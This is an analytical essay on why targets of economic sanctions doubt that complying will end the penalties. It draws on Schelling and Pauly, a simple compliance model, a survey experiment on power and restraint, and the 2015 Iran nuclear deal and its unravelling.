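# Making the promise to lift sanctions credible: how a target can know that compliance will end the penalties

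## Threats, assurances and the ways sanctions end

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or the use of assets that one or more states (the sender) impose on another state (the target), usually to change its behaviour. Much of the writing on sanctions is about whether they hurt enough and whether the sender will go through with them. A target also has to consider whether the restrictions will end if it does what the sender asks. If it expects to stay under sanctions either way, complying means giving something up for nothing in return. Iran's leaders have had to weigh this in every round of nuclear diplomacy, and any state that faced penalties under an international agreement on AI would have to weigh it too.

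In *The Art of Coercion*, Reid Pauly (2025) reports that US threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. He thinks weak threats don't explain enough of the failures. His closing chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, illustrates another cause with the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which hackers with links to North Korea released a program that locked the files on Windows computers and demanded $300 to $600. The attack targeted 230,000 computers in 150 countries. A week later about 300 victims had paid, a little over 0.1 percent, and the hackers had taken some $95,000. The files were already locked, so victims had no reason to think the threat was a bluff. On Pauly's account, they doubted that paying would unlock the files.

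Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world* followed two of these victims through the week. Robert Gren, who worked from home in Kraków, was willing to pay for his family photographs and work files. He spent three days looking for anyone who had paid and recovered their data, found nobody he could verify, and let the deadline pass. Mark Pendergraft, a partner in a land-surveying firm near Seattle, sent $600 and for the next four days saw only a message that no payment had arrived. WannaCry's design was at fault. Most ransomware creates a separate payment address for each victim, so that money at an address identifies the payer, but WannaCry used three addresses for everybody. Partly for this reason, Check Point Research advised victims not to pay in *WannaCry* (2017), published two days into the outbreak. Pendergraft's files came back on the Wednesday. On the Thursday, Gren's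 screen also showed a message that his payment had arrived and decryption could start, although he had paid nothing.

The evidence on how the hackers treated those who paid is less clear than Pauly suggests. The Conversation's *WannaCry hackers had no intention of giving users their files back* found no report of a recovery after nearly 170 payments. But IBTimes UK's *WannaCry* cites Mikko Hypponen of the security firm F-Secure, who said his company had confirmed some 200 decryptions after payment. If he was right, paying was much more likely to work than it seemed at the time, but victims still refused because they could act only on what they could find out. Besides distrust, the hackers collected little because some people had backups and others could not easily buy bitcoin.

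The economist Thomas Schelling had stated the general principle half a century earlier in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966). He separated brute force, by which a state takes what it wants, from coercion, by which it makes somebody else hand it over. The victim must anticipate coercive violence, and it must be "avoidable by accommodation". The pain must also "appear contingent on his behavior", so every threat needs a matching assurance, possibly unspoken, that compliance will spare him. Schelling gives an everyday version in the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, where "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person also hears "And if you stop I won't."

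Monteiro (2010), in *Why U.S. Power Does Not Deter Challenges*, states the condition that a target must expect punishment if and only if it defies. This requires both a credible threat and a credible assurance, but governments spend most of their effort on the threat. Pauly counted the statements in US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances. The count is a fair measure of attention but a poorer measure of what targets believed, since, as Pauly insists, an assurance can be implicit.

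Schelling added that coercion can work only when the target's pain gives the coercer little satisfaction compared with what the target could do for it. A sender that values the damage from sanctions for its own sake has no reason to lift them. In Pauly's example, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, implied in 2022 that sanctions were meant to weaken Russia into the future, which undercut any suggestion that a Russian withdrawal from Ukraine would end them.

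### Assurance and reward

Pauly defines coercion as the use of threats to bend a target to one's will, with at least three parts: a punishment, a demand, and an assurance that the punishment will not follow if the target meets the demand. With sanctions, the punishment has often already begun, so the assurance becomes a promise to end it. A reward, by contrast, gives the target a benefit, such as aid or a trade agreement, that it would not have had if the sender had left it alone.

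People easily confuse assurances with rewards. *Credible Commitments*, a teaching text on strategy, divides conditional moves into threats, which are pledges to impose costs, and promises, which are pledges to provide benefits. Under this kind of division, lifting sanctions tends to count as a benefit, like foreign aid. Pauly objects that an assurance is "neither stick nor carrot; it is the conditionality of the stick." A sender that releases a target's own frozen bank deposits is ending a harm it began, whereas a loan of the same size would be a reward.

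The distinction between lifting a penalty and offering a reward matters for diagnosing why a target resists. A sender that meets resistance may conclude that its offer is too small and add money to it. If the target resists because it does not believe the sender, the money is another promise it will doubt. Bribes, as Pauly puts it, do not address the sources of suspicion. After ten years of sanctions, though, the distinction can be hard to feel. The target's businesses would experience the end of an oil ban as a gain, and the sender's voters might see it as a gift to an enemy, which makes relief politically difficult.

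In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States used a threat, a reward and an assurance together. It threatened to invade Cuba unless Soviet missiles left the island, secretly offered to withdraw its own Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and pledged not to invade if the Soviet missiles went. The offer on Turkey counts as a reward because the Jupiters predated the crisis and were not part of the threat over Cuba. Pauly argues that the assurance did more than the reward. He relies on the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who found in Russian archives that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to recommend accepting President Kennedy's letter of 27 October, which did not include the missile trade. Pauly acknowledges that his is a minority view among scholars.

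### Who imposes sanctions and how they lift them

A single state, the European Union or the United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions, and a target may face sanctions from all three at once. In the United States, Congress imposes some sanctions by statute, and the president imposes others by executive order under powers that Congress has delegated. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most of them and keeps the lists of people, firms and ships that Americans may not deal with. In the European Union, member governments must agree unanimously to impose sanctions, which usually lapse after a set period unless those governments renew them. The Security Council can oblige every UN member to apply sanctions. Imposing or lifting them requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

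Primary sanctions apply to the sender's citizens and companies, and to transactions that pass through its territory or banks. Secondary sanctions threaten firms and banks in third countries with penalties, such as losing access to the sender's market or currency, if they deal with the target. An Asian refinery that buys the target's oil may break no local law and still lose access to dollar payments.

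When sanctions include secondary sanctions, businesses in third countries must also believe that relief will last. A bank in one of these countries may choose not to open accounts if it expects the penalties to return in two years, which would leave the target with formal relief but very little trade. Pauly proposes a separate US Treasury office to handle relief. It would tie each sanction to a specific demand, explain to private firms what the relief covers, and check whether business had resumed.

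Relief itself takes several legal forms. The main difference between them is what has to happen for the penalty to come back.

| Form of relief | What the sender does | What brings the penalty back |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Permits transactions that the sanctions otherwise forbid. A specific licence covers a named applicant; a general licence is a published permission for a whole class of transactions. | The licence expires, or the issuing office withdraws it. |
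| Waiver | Decides, through the executive and usually for a limited time, not to apply a sanction that a statute requires. | The executive does not renew the waiver, or cancels it. |
| Suspension | Halts the sanctions temporarily and leaves their legal basis in place. | The suspension runs out, or the sender ends it. |
| Termination | Removes the legal basis of the sanctions. | The sender takes new legal action: a statute, an order or a resolution. |

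Forms of sanctions relief differ in what happens if officials do nothing. A waiver with an end date expires and the penalty returns, so the target needs a new decision in its favour every few months. Termination keeps the penalty lifted unless officials take new legal action, so it protects the target only to the extent that such action is difficult. A president can often use an executive order to reimpose sanctions that an earlier president ended the same way.

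A sender can also write an expiry date, or sunset, into the sanctions so that they end without further action. Pauly recommends this as much for political reasons as for legal ones. If sanctions lapse on their own, nobody has to appear to reward an adversary. The Security Council has used sunsets in the past. However, the sanctions may also lapse when the target has conceded nothing, unless the sender can get the votes to renew them.

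### Why relief is hard to promise once sanctions are in force

Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop someone from starting something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make someone act. A deterrent threat implies an assurance that the other side won't be punished if it holds back, and each day without punishment helps confirm this. Compellence often works differently, because the coercer administers the punishment until the other side acts. The target therefore has no such evidence and must act first, trusting that the punishment will then stop. Schelling thought such assurances hard to demonstrate in advance, except through a long record of keeping one's word.

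Most sanctions that a target is negotiating over are of this kind. Pauly argues that sanctions are generally "on" during the talks, so the sender must commit to lifting them, while military force is often "off", so the sender need only commit to not using it. He infers that a promise to lift sanctions should be harder to make believable than a promise to refrain from force.

The contrast has limits, as Pauly notes, because force already in motion also needs a decision to stop it. In 1940 the German commander outside Rotterdam threatened to bomb the city and ordered preparations for the raid to make the threat convincing. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the attack reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives.

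A leader usually cannot lift sanctions with a single order. A US president may need Congress to leave a waiver power in the statute, and lawmakers who build a sanctions package by trading favours tend to make it broad and hard to undo. After Russia interfered in the 2016 US election, Congress passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (2017), which deliberately limited the president's ability to lift the penalties. Under its cyber provisions, the president had to show that Russia had tried to reduce its intrusions, and Congress had at least 30 days to vote on any change. These limits strengthened the sanctions as a threat but made relief less likely, a trade-off that Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

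US practice loosely fits this picture. Between 2009 and 2019, according to figures that Pauly cites, OFAC added twice as many people, firms, ships and aircraft to its lists as it removed. Its annual rate of removal under the first Trump administration was a quarter of the average under Obama. The figures do not indicate how many of those listed had changed their behaviour, so they cannot show that the United States kept punishing targets that complied. But a target's advisers can see from them that additions are much more common than removals.

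Occasionally compliance alone is enough to end a penalty. Pauly's example is the McKinley Tariff of 1890, which gave American sugar growers a subsidy that growers in Hawaii, then an independent kingdom, could not claim. A depression followed in the islands. Many planters who had opposed annexation by the United States came to support it, because it would make them domestic producers with access to the subsidy. Few modern demands work this way. A state that gives up centrifuges or withdraws troops still has to wait for another government to lift the penalty.

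It remains open whether promises to lift sanctions are harder to believe than promises not to use force. Pauly concludes that they are by reasoning; his case studies treat economic and military pressure together, and he leaves the comparison to later research. He even suggests that the assurance dilemma may have been milder for South Africa, which faced economic pressure alone. Promises to lift sanctions should also be easier to check, because a target can hold back part of its concession until it sees relief begin, for example when the first tanker loads, whereas no single event shows that a promise not to invade has been kept.

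Once the sender lifts the sanctions, however, it must also keep its promise not to reimpose them. Pauly counts the US decision in 2018 to reimpose the sanctions it had waived under the Iran nuclear deal as a case of a coercer publicly violating its assurances.

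## The target's calculation and the sender's dilemma

A target deciding whether to give in compares what it expects to suffer if it defies with what it expects to suffer if it complies. Let S be the cost of the sanctions to the target, and C the cost of complying, which covers whatever security, income or prestige it loses by meeting the demand. Let t be the chance that sanctions continue after defiance, and r the chance that they continue after compliance, both as the target judges them. Defiance then costs tS on average, and compliance costs C plus rS. The target does better to comply when

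(t − r)S > C

Suppose that S is 100 and C is 45, and that the target estimates t at 0.7 and r at 0.2. The left side is 50, which is more than C, so the target complies. Now suppose the sender takes a harsher line, perhaps by writing the sanctions into a statute that is hard to repeal. The target becomes surer that sanctions will follow defiance (t rises to 0.9), but it also doubts more that compliance would end them (r rises to 0.5). The left side falls to 40, which is less than C, so the target defies.

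| Sender's posture | S | t | r | (t − r)S | Target's choice if C = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 100 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 50 | Comply |
| Harsher, with a weaker assurance | 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40 | Defy |
| Harsher, with the assurance intact | 100 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 70 | Comply |
| Harsher and more painful, with a weaker assurance | 120 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 48 | Comply |
| Very painful, but unconditional | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Defy |

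More pain can make up for a weak assurance as long as some gap between t and r remains. Pauly calls the decision a "concession gamble" and accepts that targets will run a bigger risk of being punished after they comply to escape a worse punishment for defying. He thinks this happened in 2003, when Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work after the US invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to give it assurances. But Iran's concessions were partial, and it moved some of the programme underground.

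If the target also expects a reward worth R with probability q, the left side of the same sum grows by qR. In the second row of the table, a reward of 10 would change the outcome only if the target thought the chance of getting it was above 50%.

The numbers are invented and the model is only an illustration. It assumes that the target is a single decision-maker who cares about average outcomes and can put every cost on one scale. It also assumes one all-or-nothing choice, and sanctions that hurt equally whether the target has complied or defied. Real targets often make part of a concession and wait. Their leaders may also care more about their own survival than about the national economy, in which case S and C should measure the costs to those leaders. Still, the condition helps separate how likely the penalty is from how much it depends on what the target does, which senders tend to merge.

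### What relief is worth if it may not last

The condition above assumes that sanctions either end or don't, but a sender can also lift them and bring them back later. Pauly separates the short-term fear that relief will never come from the long-term fear that it will not last. The term r represents only the short-term fear, so the long-term fear needs another formula.

Let relief be worth b a year to the target, let d be the rate at which the target discounts the future, and let h be the risk of reversal, the yearly probability that the sender takes relief away although the target still complies. Each further year of relief counts for less, both because it is further off and because relief is less likely to have survived until then. Adding up all future years, with time treated as continuous, gives a present value of

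b / (d + h)

A yearly risk of reversal has the same effect on the value of relief as an equal increase in the discount rate. With b at 10 and d at 5 percent, relief that is certain to last is worth 200. The value falls fastest at low levels of risk, dropping to 100 at a risk of 5 percent a year and to about 33 at 25 percent. If the concession means a one-time loss of 45 for the target, and defiance would make the sanctions permanent, the target should comply only if the yearly risk is below about 17 percent.

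Patient targets lose the most from the risk that relief will be reversed. A government that discounts the future at 20 percent, perhaps because it may not survive the next winter, values permanent relief at 50 and relief with a 25 percent risk of reversal at about 22. It loses a little over half the value, while the patient government in the first example loses five sixths. Pauly argues that the short-term fear matters more, since weak targets have to think about survival before they can plan for prosperity. That seems right for a state close to collapse, but less convincing for one that has already lived under sanctions for a decade and could do so for another.

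The formula holds b and h constant and assumes that lost relief never returns. In practice, the risk is probably concentrated around changes of government in the sender country. Trade also recovers slowly, so an early reversal may deprive the target of most of what it hoped to gain. On the other hand, the formula omits anything the target could recover by taking back its concession.

### Why a sender might go back on its word

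A sender can sincerely promise to lift sanctions and still have reason to break that promise later. The promise is useful before the target concedes because it may bring about the concession. Once the sender has what it wanted, lifting the sanctions may gain it little more. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a party would benefit from binding itself now but cannot stop itself from choosing differently later. Courts can often enforce contracts within a country, but states have no institution above them that can make and enforce law, as Robert Jervis noted in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). If the sender breaks its promise, the target can therefore seldom appeal to anyone with the power to enforce it.

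The concession can also make the problem worse by weakening the target. Pauly points out that when Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it gave up its border fortifications along with the land. Hawaii's sugar growers came to rely on American buyers under a trade agreement that the kingdom had made with Washington in 1876. When the agreement came up for renewal, the United States used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

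A sender may even see a benefit in punishing a target that has complied. In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez* and forty crew members. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, pressed for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release, because he wanted to deter others from taking hostages. "We should not give the impression that we will stop," he told colleagues. A sender could keep sanctions in place for a similar reason, to warn other governments.

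Many scholars have regarded assurance as automatic. Sanctions also cost the sender, through lost exports, more expensive imports and the effort of enforcement, so a sender that already has what it wants would be foolish to continue them. The target knows this and has no reason to fear that sanctions will continue after it complies. Pauly traces this view to a standard model of why wars start, which scholars later extended to coercion. On this view, r is close to zero and the condition reduces to tS > C, so the sender need only worry about whether the target believes the threat and whether the sanctions would hurt enough.

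The argument has some force, especially where the sender's own businesses are losing money and say so. But it assumes the sender is a single actor whose aims stay the same. Pauly objects that senders often have several disputes with a target at once, share control of the penalty with others, or learn something from the concession that changes their minds. A large economy that sanctions a small one may also lose so little that self-interest gives it little reason to lift the sanctions. The automatic view should therefore hold best between partners that trade heavily with each other, and worst where a powerful state sanctions a much weaker one.

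### The assurance dilemma

Pauly's assurance dilemma concerns what happens to r when a sender tries to raise t. He describes two ways in which strengthening a threat can weaken the assurance. The first is a gradual trade-off. A more powerful sender can carry out its threats more easily, but that power also leaves the target less protected after it complies. In the second, the sender passes a point where it loses control over lifting the penalty. It may bring in allies whose agreement it then needs, or limit the president's power to lift the penalty by law, as Congress did over Russia in 2017.

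Pauly has not always put the trade-off so strongly. In his doctoral thesis, *Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't* (2019), he wrote that the existing literature implied such a trade-off, but proposed instead that threats and assurances do not always move together in credibility. His later book describes an inverse relationship between the two kinds of credibility, but he still maintains there that a sender can calm a target's fears without softening the threat. The dilemma is best read as a tendency that a careful sender can work against. In the table above, that sender would try to reach the third row without slipping into the second.

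*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) draws on other scholars' histories for two older cases in which targets defied the United States because they expected war with it either way. American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea in October 1950. According to Thomas Christensen, this convinced Mao Zedong that war with the United States was coming whatever he did, and he dismissed the American promises of restraint that followed. Germany resumed submarine attacks on American ships in early 1917. On Wolford's account, German leaders had concluded that the United States would probably enter the war anyway to protect its loans to Britain and France. The Korean case fits the dilemma well because the display of strength itself destroyed the credibility of the assurance. In the German case, the doubt came from American financial interests and did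 not depend on a stronger American threat.

The broader record is harder to interpret. Pauly's range of 18 to 31 percent for the success of US threats comes from three separate counts: 18 percent by Blechman and Kaplan in 1978, 29 percent by George and Simons in 1994, and 31 percent by Art in 2003. The rates for other senders are not much higher. Pauly cites an average of 35 percent across the major studies of coercion, and 36 percent for demands by states that outspend the target militarily.

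If power were enough, stronger states should succeed more often than they do. But their low success rate is only weak evidence for the assurance dilemma. A target defies whenever (t − r)S is less than C, so we cannot tell from the number of failures whether targets doubted the threat, doubted the assurance, or thought the demand too costly to accept. Todd Sechser argues that strong states fail for another reason, which is that weak targets resist to gain a reputation for toughness and deter further demands. Cebul and colleagues consider this explanation needlessly complicated. They argue that a target has nothing to gain by giving in to the first demand if it expects more whatever it does.

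Pauly nevertheless counts 15 successes (71 percent) among 21 attempts to make a state give up or limit a nuclear programme through economic or military threats. He thinks senders did well partly because they found inventive ways to assure targets. However, he counts any nuclear concession as a success, even a partial or temporary one, and says the success rate is not evidence for or against the dilemma. He also warns of a selection effect. Targets that distrust the sender do not concede, so broken promises should be rare in the historical record even if the fear of them is common.

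### A survey experiment on power and restraint

Historical cases usually differ in several ways at once, so Cebul and colleagues ran an experiment. In March 2018 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, after preregistering their design and hypotheses. Each respondent played a foreign policy adviser to a US president in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If the United States refused, China would harass American patrols in nearby waters and might fight them. If it agreed, the Chinese president looked forward to peaceful relations.

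Two features of the story varied at random. The first was whether the United States or China had military superiority in the region and would win a conflict. The second was China's past conduct. All respondents read that in 2020 China and Vietnam had agreed to divide the Paracels, another disputed group of islands. Half then read that China had kept to the agreement, and the rest that it had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate.

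Respondents chose among four replies to China, from accepting the demand to refusing it even if more than 100 Americans would die. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to contest the US military presence if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so later even if the United States agreed. These ratings come close to measuring t and r directly.

The article and its online appendix (2020) give the average effects below. Both credibility scales run from 0 to 4. A higher assurance score means more confidence that China would leave US forces alone after a concession.

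| What varied | Belief in the threat | Belief in the assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

As the theory predicts, respondents facing a stronger China were more inclined to believe its threat and less inclined to believe its promise. But the effect on belief in the threat was about twice as large, so they became more willing to give in. In the terms of the compliance condition, t rose by more than r. Cebul and colleagues suggest that this happened because respondents were initially undecided about the threat, which left plenty of room for it to become more credible. Where a target already believes the threat, extra power might add little to the threat's credibility and do more to weaken the assurance. That is plausible and may describe the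 United States, but they did not test it.

A reputation for restraint had no such drawback. It raised belief in the assurance, left belief in the threat roughly unchanged, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. Cebul and colleagues give two reasons a good record should help. It may be evidence that the sender's aims are limited, and it may also serve as collateral, since a sender that expects to make demands of other states would suffer later for cheating this one. They add in a note that only the second reason addresses the commitment problem. A sender's modest aims today are little help if its interests will change once the target has conceded.

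After a strict correction for running several tests, reputation still had a clearly significant effect on how far people trusted the promise. The effect of power was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level in the simplest comparison, though it was once the analysis controlled for respondents' characteristics. Both effects were modest, with reputation on its own accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in trust.

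Ordinary citizens may also reason differently from leaders. To check this, Cebul and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. In this group, the effect of reputation on willingness to resist was about 50% larger than in the full sample, and power no longer had a clear effect. They read this as a sign that people who think more strategically worry more about what a strong China would do next. But college-educated people over 40 are still a weak proxy for foreign ministers. The group is also small and the margins of error are wide, so the difference could be chance, as they partly concede.

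The survey's wording may also have led the experiment to overstate the effect of a record of conduct on its own. Respondents who read about the broken agreement also read that Vietnam doubted China would ever be satisfied with a compromise, which comes close to giving them the answer to the question about later demands. The questionnaire also asked for the policy choice before the two likelihoods, so some people may have adjusted their estimates to fit a choice they had already made. This matters for the claim that reputation worked through the assurance, where Cebul and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other, unmeasured causes.

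The experiment's largest limitation for sanctions is its scenario, which concerned territory and naval patrols and in which the punishment had not begun. Respondents judged whether China would hold back after a concession, which is closer to a promise not to use force than to a promise to lift an embargo already in place. The experiment gives some reason to think that a sender's treatment of one target affects what the next one believes, but it does not show how long such a reputation lasts, or whether it attaches to the state or only to the leader who earned it.

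### When a sender needs to give an assurance at all

Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus give assurances a smaller role. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), they model when two states that may go to war would use threats and when they would use assurances. Usually there is a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Within that range, they find threats widely useful, because a state that can credibly threaten to fight can hold out for a better deal. Assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them, which can happen because the sides place too little value on compromise or because power is shifting between them.

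This seems to contradict Schelling and Pauly, who hold that every coercive threat needs an assurance. Part of the disagreement is over the word "assurance", which some scholars, unlike Pauly, reserve for explicit pledges. If a target already assumes that compliance will end the penalty, the requirement is met and an explicit pledge adds nothing. Kydd and McManus also counted explicit statements by US presidents about the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1989, and Pauly reports that they found nearly twenty times as many threats as assurances. He takes numbers like these as a sign that assurances are neglected. In Kydd and McManus's model, the imbalance could be sensible, because presidents would need threats more often.

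The two papers still differ on how common the exceptions are. Kydd and McManus rely on leaders being punished at home for breaking a public promise, and Cebul and colleagues doubt that this punishment is severe enough to convince a foreign adversary. Kydd and McManus's model is also about avoiding a war that has not started, whereas with sanctions the harm that both sides might prefer to avoid is usually under way. But the exception for shifting power applies quite naturally to sanctions. A state that dismantles a weapons programme in return for relief is weaker afterwards and less able to respond to a broken promise. By Kydd and McManus's reasoning, then, a sender that demands disarmament would need to give an assurance, whereas one that wants a tariff cut or the release of a prisoner might not.

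## The Iran nuclear deal and the withdrawal of 2018

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others promised to lift the sanctions they had imposed because of it. Less than three years later the United States withdrew and reimposed its sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

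### What each side gave up

Much of the deal concerned enrichment, in which centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while a weapon needs about 90 percent. According to Pauly's summary of the terms, Iran had to uninstall two-thirds of its centrifuges, enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, ship nearly all its enriched uranium abroad and redesign its reactor at Arak. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would monitor the supply chain from the uranium mills onward. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to build a bomb, so that the United States would have time to detect the attempt and destroy the plants.

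Iran had to take the agreed steps before the main sanctions came off. The United States issued its waivers on 18 October 2015, when the deal took effect, but they would start only once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had confirmed Iran's work. The IAEA did so on 16 January 2016, and the senders lifted these sanctions the same day. The U.S. Departments of the Treasury and State's *Guidance Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016) lists the American steps and notes the UN ones. A briefing by the law firm Steptoe, *JCPOA Implementation Day Ushers in Extensive, but Still Risk-Fraught, Iran Sanctions Relief*, covers the European ones.

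| Sanctions | What changed on 16 January 2016 | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| US secondary sanctions under statutes | Waivers took effect. | The statutes, and the need to renew the waivers |
| US secondary sanctions under executive orders | The president revoked four orders and parts of a fifth. | His power to issue new orders |
| US primary sanctions | OFAC opened a few exceptions, for passenger aircraft, foreign subsidiaries of American firms, carpets and foodstuffs. | The general ban on American business with Iran |
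| EU nuclear-related economic and financial sanctions | The EU terminated them. | An arms embargo and some proliferation sanctions |
| UN sanctions | The earlier Security Council resolutions ended. | New limits on arms and missiles, and a clause that could bring the old sanctions back |

The American secondary sanctions had covered banking, insurance, energy, shipping, ports, cars, gold and industrial metals. They did much to keep third-country firms out of Iran, and lifting them was the least durable part of the sanctions relief. A US president could restore them just by no longer renewing waivers, whereas the EU would have needed a new unanimous decision to restore its own sanctions.

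The president had little choice but to waive most of the statutory sanctions rather than terminate them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2016), he could terminate them only by certifying that Iran had stopped supporting terrorism and had verifiably dismantled its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its ballistic missiles. The deal covered only the nuclear programme. The United States promised instead that by October 2023 it would "seek" legislation to end the sanctions it had waived, which left the outcome to a future Congress.

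### Why Pauly counts the deal as a successful assurance

In April 2015 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, told his officials not to trust the other side's promises, "because when they have achieved their objectives they will laugh at you." Iran agreed to the deal three months later. Pauly attributes this partly to the pain of sanctions. Iran's crude exports had fallen by half between 2011 and 2013, and its economy had shrunk by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014. But he argues that pain alone would not have been enough, and that the Americans also addressed Iran's specific reasons for doubting them.

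Iran worried about entangled demands, in which a sender ties several demands to one penalty so that meeting one brings no relief. The United States had sanctioned Iran since 1979 over terrorism, human rights and missiles as well as the nuclear programme. Wendy Sherman, who led the American negotiators, recalled a "very tangled mess" in which they had to decide for themselves which sanctions counted as nuclear. Iran's central bank was one such case. The United States and the EU had cut it off from foreign finance, citing money laundering, but Gary Samore, a former White House arms control official, later said that "of course" the nuclear programme was the target. The central bank kept its money-laundering label but regained its foreign assets and its access to SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments. The final text also made it a violation to reimpose the lifted sanctions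 under another justification.

Iran also worried about spoilers, meaning actors other than the negotiating government that could keep or restore the penalty on their own. Richard Nephew, a State Department sanctions official, told Pauly that the Iranians asked outright what would happen if a Republican took over. The Americans answered that international agreements tend to survive changes of government, and that the rest of the world would criticise a president who backed out. But in March 2015 forty-seven Republican senators warned Iran in an open letter that "the stroke of a pen" could undo an agreement the Senate had not ratified.

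Congress might also have ended the deal immediately by passing new sanctions. To reduce this risk, the Obama administration negotiated the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) with Congress. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the president had to send any agreement to Congress within five days and could not waive statutory sanctions during the review. Congress had until 17 September 2015 to disapprove, and if it did nothing the deal would stand. The president could veto a disapproval, so opponents needed two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The Senate passed INARA by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 400 to 25, two months before the negotiators finished. Robert Einhorn, who had helped design the sanctions at the State Department, believed INARA's passage essentially guaranteed that the deal would come into force.

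INARA did much less to secure the deal after 2015. It did not stop a later president from ending the waivers, and it required the president to certify Iran's compliance every 90 days. If the president refused, Congress could use a fast-track procedure to restore sanctions. Rosaleen Carroll, in a commentary for the Stimson Center (2024), objects that the conditions for certifying were vaguer than those of the deal, and that a president needed no evidence to refuse. In the previous section's terms, INARA lowered the chance that sanctions would continue after compliance (r) but did little about the yearly risk of reversal (h).

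Israel could also have undermined a deal, since it might have bombed Iran's nuclear plants whatever Iran agreed with the United States. The Obama administration withheld the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs that Israel needed, shared US strike plans with it, and sent so many senior visitors in 2012 that an attack would have embarrassed both governments. Israel's debate over a strike died down that year. Pauly thinks it suggestive that Iran began negotiating afterwards, but its secret talks with the United States had opened by the summer of 2012, at about the time the debate died down.

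Finally, Iran might have feared that admitting to past weapons work would bring new demands. The IAEA had already published a detailed account of that work in 2011, and the senders did not press Iran to reveal more than they already knew. Israeli agents took Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and Pauly finds that the archive mainly added detail to what the IAEA had reported. But he has no document showing that the Americans shared their evidence with Iran during the talks, so this part of his case is weaker than the others.

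Two other common explanations for the deal are that Iran elected a more moderate president, Hassan Rouhani, in June 2013, and that the United States offered that August to consider limited enrichment on Iranian soil. Pauly replies that the secret talks began before Rouhani's election, and that Iran had assumed for years that any settlement would let it enrich. Both replies have some force, but Iran made its concessions only after the election and the offer. Most of the evidence about what Iran believed comes from interviews with Obama administration officials, who had reason to think well of their own diplomacy. The assurance seems to have been good enough for a target that sanctions were hurting badly, but it is harder to tell how much each of the American efforts added.

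### Relief in practice, 2016 to 2018

Iran's oil exports recovered quickly, from just over a million barrels a day before the deal to 2.7 million in June 2018. According to International Crisis Group's *On Thin Ice* (2019), the economy grew by 1.6 percent in the year before the deal, 12.5 percent in the year after it took effect and 3.7 percent in the year after that. (Pauly gives 13.4 percent for 2016.) The jump came largely from oil. Trade with the EU was about €14.8 billion in the first nine months of 2017, 1.6 times the figure for the same period a year earlier.

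Oil could recover faster than investment because the wells and the customers already existed, and because a refinery that buys a cargo takes a risk for only a few weeks, while a bank that finances a factory needs relief to last for years. End dates had already mattered under the interim agreement that preceded the deal. Its relief ran for six months at first, and extensions lasted from a few days to about seven months. The State Department warned companies that any permitted business had to end before the relief was due to expire.

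After January 2016 large international banks mostly stayed away from Iran. Some had paid billions of dollars in American fines for earlier dealings with sanctioned countries. The remaining American sanctions could also still reach foreign companies on grounds unrelated to the nuclear programme, as the law firm Davis Polk's *JCPOA Implementation Day Raises New Sanctions Challenges* warned. Much of the worry was over the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces that owns businesses across the economy and stayed under sanctions. Nephew later wrote that the United States had deliberately encouraged the idea that the Guards were everywhere, to scare companies away from even legal trade. It could not easily reverse that impression once it wanted the trade to resume. The Obama administration sent officials to explain the new rules to companies, and British and German officials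 pressed their own state-owned banks, without success.

For *The Iran Nuclear Deal at Two* (2018), the conflict-research organisation International Crisis Group surveyed more than 60 senior managers at multinational companies that were pursuing business in Iran. Since the deal took effect, 79 percent of the firms had delayed their plans, and 57 percent gave American sanctions as the main reason. The report describes this as fear that sanctions would return, but the following year's report describes the same answer as "existing or potential" sanctions, so the survey does not cleanly separate concern about remaining sanctions from fear that lifted ones would return. The managers answered in the first year of the Trump presidency, and the sample excluded firms that had ruled Iran out altogether. Iran's weak regulation and corruption also deterred investors.

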